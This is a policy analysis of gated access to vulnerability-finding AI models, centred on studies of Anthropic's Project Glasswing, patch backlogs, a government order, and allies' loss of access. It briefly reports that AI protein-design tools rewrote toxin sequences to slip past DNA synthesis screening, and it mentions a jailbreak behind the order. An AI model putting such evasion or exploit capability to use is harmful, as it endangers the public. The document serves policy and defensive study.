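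A narrow agreement seems more plausible. China's draft and the US order both cite concern about attacks on infrastructure, and the two governments could agree on tests that every model must undergo before publication, with a waiting period for those that score above a set level. Compliance would be easier to verify than with most arms agreements because anyone can test a published model, but by then a violation would be irreversible. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a poor place to negotiate the agreement because China is not a member.

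#### Controls at a later point

A design for a virus is harmless until somebody makes it. Most laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist manufacturers, many of which compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. This screening applies whichever model produced the design, even if the user has removed the model's safeguards. It has gaps, because some manufacturers do not screen and laboratories can buy machines to make DNA themselves.

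AI can also help people evade the screening. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues used open protein-design tools to rewrite the sequences of known toxins, and some screening software missed many of the results. After updates, the software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. A legal duty on every manufacturer to screen, with regular tests of this kind, would reduce the danger from open models more reliably than any rule about who may download them.

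Hacking has no comparable bottleneck, because an attacker can send an exploit over the internet as soon as the model has written it. The last chance to stop the attack is at the target, which can install patches quickly and limit what an intruder can reach. These measures also work against attackers who use free models. The British cyber centre found in November that such attackers were still exploiting familiar weaknesses.

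## Measuring what a restriction achieves and whom it harms

An access restriction works if it leads to fewer attacks and safer software than open release would, turns away few legitimate users, and does not simply send attackers to other models or other victims. Researchers can partly measure each outcome, but every measure has a weakness.

| Sign of success | What to count | Why the count can mislead |
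|---|---|---|
| Less misuse | Attacks that used the restricted capability | Victims rarely know which model an attacker used |
| More protection | Flaws that vendors repair and users patch | Public records show publication much better than installation |
| Few legitimate users lost | Refusals, delays, successful appeals | People who never apply leave no record |
| No shift of harm | Attacks with other models or on other targets | These might have risen anyway |

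### Attacks that did not happen

A provider knows how many people it refused, but not what they would have done with the model or what they used instead. Suppose a restriction blocks 100 attackers who would each have caused the same damage, and that a less useful model reduces the damage proportionally. If 70 of them switch to a downloadable model that is half as useful and the other 30 give up, the restriction prevents 65% of the harm. If all 100 switch to a model that is nine-tenths as useful, it prevents 10%, though the provider records the same 100 refusals.

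Attack statistics don't settle whether the restrictions work either. In November, the British cyber centre reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, which happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were both restricting access to their strongest models. The restrictions may have failed, or attacks might have risen further without them.

Serious attacks are also rare enough that chance can hide a real improvement. The 13 firms in the study below publish about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploit within three months, or 39 in half a year. A gate that cut the half-year total by a fifth would lower it to about 31, but chance alone often moves a total of 39 by six or more.

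### Mosk's study of Project Glasswing

Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, measured protection instead, using public records of software flaws. His study covers 13 firms. Twelve were launch partners in April 2026, and IBM joined in May. The twelve are Anthropic itself, the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation.

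To estimate what Claude Mythos Preview added, Mosk needed a comparison group of firms that certainly did not have it. His main group is 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic's ownership rule had barred Chinese-controlled companies since September 2025, and they stayed barred in June 2026, when about 150 more organisations got access. Many Chinese firms also make products similar to those of the firms with access, such as phones, routers and operating systems. Anthropic bars Russian firms too, but few of them publish flaws in the international CVE catalogue. Adding nine Russian firms brings in only 10 more flaws and leaves the result unchanged.

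The main comparison runs from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch. Mosk estimates

log(1 + N_it) = α_i + δ_t + β · Access_it + ε_it

where N_it is the number of flaws published in firm i's products in month t. The term α_i absorbs lasting differences between firms, δ_t absorbs whatever affects all firms in a given month, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. Access_it equals one once a firm has the model. The coefficient β therefore measures how much more the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew than the Chinese firms' did.

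Mosk estimates β at 0.784, which corresponds to an increase of about 120%. The Glasswing firms averaged 29 flaws a month each before the launch, so this is about 36 more per firm per month. The raw average rose much further, to about 116, mostly because of Google and Microsoft. These two firms don't dominate the estimate because using the logarithm gives each firm's proportional growth equal weight.

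The additional flaws included serious ones. High-impact flaws, which allow above-median damage to a system, rose by about 150%, and flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network without an account roughly doubled. Flaws such as missing permission checks, which no automatic test can confirm, rose about as much as memory errors, which AI tools can easily confirm by making a program crash.

The firms' own security teams published about 4 finds per firm per month before they had access to Mythos and 32 afterwards. Mosk calls this the most direct evidence that the model produced new knowledge. But reports from outside researchers, who did not have Mythos, also rose, from about 18 to 54, which is a larger increase in raw numbers. Some of these researchers were probably using public AI models, and the main estimate of Mythos's effect may include part of their work.

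JPMorganChase published no flaws in the period, presumably because it is a bank and does not sell software. Mosk's data therefore cannot show whether the model helped the bank protect its own systems. The same would be true of the London security tester's employer and nearly every hospital or power company. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but this is weak evidence because it is a single success and the seller chose it.

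#### Where the outside researchers went

Large software companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their products. Mosk followed 7,237 such researchers and teams whom public records credited with at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Their chance of reporting anything in a given month did not change.

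This displacement looks useful, since people moved from code that Mythos was already searching to code it had not reached. But the effect is small, at about one fewer flaw every two years in Glasswing code for each of the 981 researchers who had done most of their work there. Mosk also finds signs that part of the decline had begun before the launch. Total reports to the Glasswing firms still rose because newcomers more than made up for those who left. Mosk does not yet measure what companies paid for reports, so a steady number of reports may not mean a steady income.

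#### What attackers did

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' newly published flaws within a month. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms because the Glasswing firms published many more flaws that attackers were not using. The number of exploited flaws did not change when Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese ones. If attackers exploit 6 flaws out of 400 in one month and 6 out of 900 in another, the share falls by more than half although the attackers are just as active.

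Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". Over three months, the fall relative to Chinese firms was no longer statistically significant. The Chinese comparison is also weakest here, because researchers typically find the first evidence of attacks on Chinese products 175 days after publication, but on the same day for Glasswing products. His estimates of the number of exploited flaws rule out a doubling, but not a moderate rise or fall.

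Still, Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws in the first three months. This addresses a common worry about large-scale disclosure, that each published flaw gives attackers another target.

### How well the comparison holds up

Anthropic chose its partners because their software matters, and such firms might have started finding more flaws in 2026 anyway. Mosk tested this possibility in several ways.

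| Comparison | Estimated effect on disclosures |
|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms (main estimate) | +120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms he identified by name | +90% |
| 267 Chinese firms, allowing for Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | +40% |
| Pretended launch in April 2025 | About zero |

The last row is reassuring because it suggests that the two groups were not already diverging a year earlier. The third row matters more here because Chinese firms could not use any of Anthropic's models, including Opus 4.6, which went on general sale in February. Once Mosk allows for that, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview itself falls by nearly half. The main estimate is also uncertain because the treated group has only 13 firms. Statistical methods designed for small groups give a range from about 40% to 240%.

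The comparison with large non-Chinese firms is also weak because it covers only two months after the launch, before most of the increase, and some of those firms may already have had the model. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations in April. In May, it listed Oracle alongside its partners as a company repairing flaws several times faster than before, yet Mosk counts Oracle among the firms without access. If Oracle did have access, the 40% estimate is too low. The true effect of Mythos Preview on these firms' disclosures is probably between 40% and 120%, which is still large.

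Disclosure rules also differ, and if China had tightened its rules around April 2026, the Glasswing firms would have looked better by comparison. Mosk finds no sign that it did. Published flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month, and the share that independent bodies published without needing the vendor's cooperation stayed at about three-fifths. He cannot rule out that the authorities withheld flaws that never reached a public database.

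A larger limitation is that Mosk compares firms that had a strong model with firms that did not. Under open release, all these firms would have had the model, and so would attackers. His results are therefore good evidence that access helps defenders, but they do not show that keeping others out helps anyone. They also measure what the excluded firms missed.

Providers could easily produce better evidence. When a programme has more qualified applicants than places, a provider could admit some by lottery and the rest three months later, then compare the two groups. Applicants would wait no longer on average than they do now, and the comparison would not depend on Chinese firms or on Anthropic's choice of partners.

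### The dispute over repairs

Vendors usually publish a flaw together with a fix, but customers' computers remain vulnerable until they install it, and Mosk does not observe whether they do. He does check for delays at two earlier stages. Vendors took no longer than before to fix flaws reported to them by an independent programme, the Zero Day Initiative. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, still shipped fixes within a median of one day.

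Both checks leave out flaws that nobody has yet fixed and published, and there may be many. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that pace, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months.

#### VulnCheck's count

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reached a much harsher verdict using a different source, Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports his breakdown of the 7,349 entries in the ledger as of 2 November.

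| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Anthropic's models had found 37,966 candidate flaws by then, so the 217 fixes come to about 0.6% of the total. That is an unfair measure of the maintainers' work, because Anthropic had told them about only a small part of the total. About 4% of the reported flaws had a fix. That share has fallen. Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, recorded Anthropic's figures for 22 May as 1,596 reports and 97 fixes, or about 6%. Reports have more than tripled since then, while maintainers have added about 22 fixes a month.

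The ledger probably understates repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed, and a CVE record usually appears with a fix. Garrity also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442, and treats this as a reason to doubt that the flaws were dangerous. The low number could equally mean that maintainers repaired them in time. The same ambiguity makes prevented misuse hard to measure.

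Many of the reports may also be wrong. Anthropic says outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of them. But it sent 3,225 findings, well over half of all its reports, directly to maintainers with a warning that they might include false positives. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck discusses, he found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. People have searched curl's code for flaws for decades, so other projects may get better results.

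Duplicate reports jumped from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many of them repeated the company's own other findings. The duplicates are therefore evidence of untidy reporting and show little about what outsiders can find. Garrity instead saw the jump as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws first, which would mean that the head start gating is supposed to provide was shrinking fast.

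#### Why finding outruns fixing

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, give a simple account of the cost. For each genuine flaw, it is

C_finding = (C_G + C_V) / (N_c · π_s)

where C_G is the cost of generating candidate reports, C_V the cost of checking them, N_c the number of candidates and π_s the share that turn out to be genuine. AI has made generation cheap, but people still do much of the checking. Suppose each check takes an hour. If 94% of reports are genuine, a maintainer spends a little over an hour per real flaw. At curl's rate so far, 6 genuine flaws in 25 decisions, she spends more than four. Then she still has to write, test and release a fix.

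AI can write fixes too, though not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious flaws, both with the looser safeguards that vetted users get. The models rarely closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, but a maintainer who accepts a patch without reading it could end up with a program that is still vulnerable and no longer behaves as it should.

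#### Whether the two accounts conflict

Mosk and Garrity mostly measure different things. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects. It omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and repair in their own products. Those companies employ security teams and release patches on a schedule, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

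Judging by Mosk's own figures, they may both be right. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects and is one of his 13 firms, averaged 8.9 published flaws a month before the launch and 9.5 from June to September. Over the same period, Microsoft went from about 100 to 592. One organisation proves little, but the contrast is what one would expect if access most helps organisations with paid staff to act on the results.

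The two accounts do disagree about how to judge the project. Garrity judges it by Anthropic's promise to help open-source maintainers, and by that standard it has done badly so far. If the aim was to secure the most widely used commercial software first, Mosk's evidence is encouraging. Garrity's criticism also matters for the access restriction, because a flaw that Anthropic has reported but nobody has fixed is harmless only while attackers cannot find it, and since August anyone has been able to download a model close to Mythos Preview.

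On 13 May, members of Congress wrote to the national cyber director asking for a plan to handle the volume of AI-discovered flaws and for wider controlled access for trusted defenders (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). The second request depends on the first, because giving more defenders access will help little if their findings all go to the same few volunteers.

### The security researchers' open letter

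Vetting leaves out some defenders, but the June 2026 order left out all of them. On 14 June, two days after the order, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos published the open letter against it, addressed to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the national cyber director. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 signatories by 16 June.

According to SC Media, the signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Like Anthropic, they argued that the jailbreak behind the order only enabled defensive code review, which other models could also do. They wanted future rules to be based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, and to restrict no more than public safety requires. They also asked for transparent enforcement that gives a company time to fix a problem before it faces penalties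 (Defense One, 2026).

Some signatories feared that if the government punished a company because its model could identify flaws, other companies might eventually remove that ability from their models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. The extra false alarms that Anthropic expected from its new classifier partly supported her claim. But developers have not abandoned the ability altogether, since Fable 5.1 can search for vulnerabilities.

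The letter also drew criticism from Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security start-up, who said its statements "contradict each other". They are in tension, because if other models could do the same work as Fable 5, defenders lost little when it went offline. Korman also pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway.

Stamos partly resolved the tension in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), where he said that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack, and that Fable could not find every flaw in a large program on request. If he is right, the letter makes a good case for restoring Fable and a much weaker one for unrestricted access to Mythos. The letter shows what many experienced defenders believed, but it does not measure the harm they expected.

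### Customers and allies who lost access

Businesses lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days, and there seems to be no public estimate of what this cost them. The immediate loss was probably modest for most, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and older Claude models stayed available. Firms such as Legion, which had already built a product on it, were harmed much more. Counting lost days also leaves out the continuing cost to companies that fear another order, which have to keep a second supplier ready and test their software on both models even if no order comes.

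The order raised the question of how much allied governments depend on foreign AI models. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canada's government had obtained access to Mythos only earlier that month. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Gomez has a commercial interest in the issue, but commentators without a competing product also argued that countries like Canada need guaranteed access to foreign models.

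RUSI describes similar reactions in Europe. A British group that includes the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and the European Commission proposed measures to build up European AI infrastructure. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in June but reached no conclusion about the order. RUSI also expects poorer countries to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Some of its examples, such as the Latin American model Latam-GPT, date from before June, so the order may have strengthened this trend but did not start it.

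The most detailed advice comes from Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, whose white paper the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises. They make five recommendations to Britain:

- Run frontier AI locally, as protection against a "foreign kill switch", and do not try to build a British rival to the American models.
- Enter the loss of access in national risk registers and procurement terms.
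- Negotiate guarantees of access with other governments, since commercial contracts are not enough.
- Invest in what a mid-sized country can afford, above all in training people.
- Keep spending on basic security.

The last recommendation has the best evidence. The attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet, all of which Britain can fix without anyone's permission. The first recommendation is harder to carry out because running an American model locally requires its weights, and the US government could forbid their transfer. Once Britain had the weights, the US government could no longer switch the model off, but it could stop updates, and the model would soon fall behind newer ones.

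Woodward and Rogoyski also see a weakness in the obvious fallback, open-weight models. If the United States restricted Chinese open models at home and asked its allies to do the same, the British government's main supply of AI models and its fallback would both depend on decisions in Washington. A guarantee between governments would help because it would make a sudden cut-off a diplomatic dispute instead of a matter between a company and its customers, though a later president could break it.

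They also warn the United States with the example of GPS. The possibility that Washington might withhold the signal was enough to persuade Europe to pay for its own system, Galileo. A supplier can lose its allies' trust even if it never carries out such a threat. But a navigation satellite works for years, while a country that wants its own frontier model has to keep replacing it. Most allies will probably still complain about dependence after they are no longer willing to pay to end it.

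### Does early access for a few protect everyone?

Anthropic argues that those without access to the model still benefit from it, because when Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, customers in Jakarta get the same update as customers in Chicago. Some evidence supports this. In May, Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet depends on. The outside researchers who moved to other firms' code spread the benefit further.

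The answer works best for people who mostly use well-known commercial products and install updates promptly. It does little for a hospital that runs software a local contractor wrote, because no Glasswing partner will ever look at that code. It also does little for users of open-source projects whose maintainers have not yet made the fix.

People who update slowly may even be worse off. Once a vendor publishes a flaw, others can study it and write a program that exploits it. Mosk found that the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds after the launch, relative to large non-Chinese firms, which is roughly in line with the rise in disclosures. Attackers have not yet visibly used the additional flaws, but his data cover only three months for each one, and many organisations take longer than that to patch.

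Users of Chinese products get the least protection, wherever they live. The exploited flaws in Mosk's Chinese group are mostly in routers and cameras, and criminals link infected devices of this kind into large networks. When Anthropic withholds Mythos from a Chinese router company, it also leaves that company's customers in Europe and America exposed, along with anyone the infected routers attack. Admitting the company would also be risky, because it must report any flaw to the Chinese government. Anthropic could instead scan the router software and report what it finds to the company, as it does for open-source projects. The company would still have to inform the government, but it would not have access to the model.
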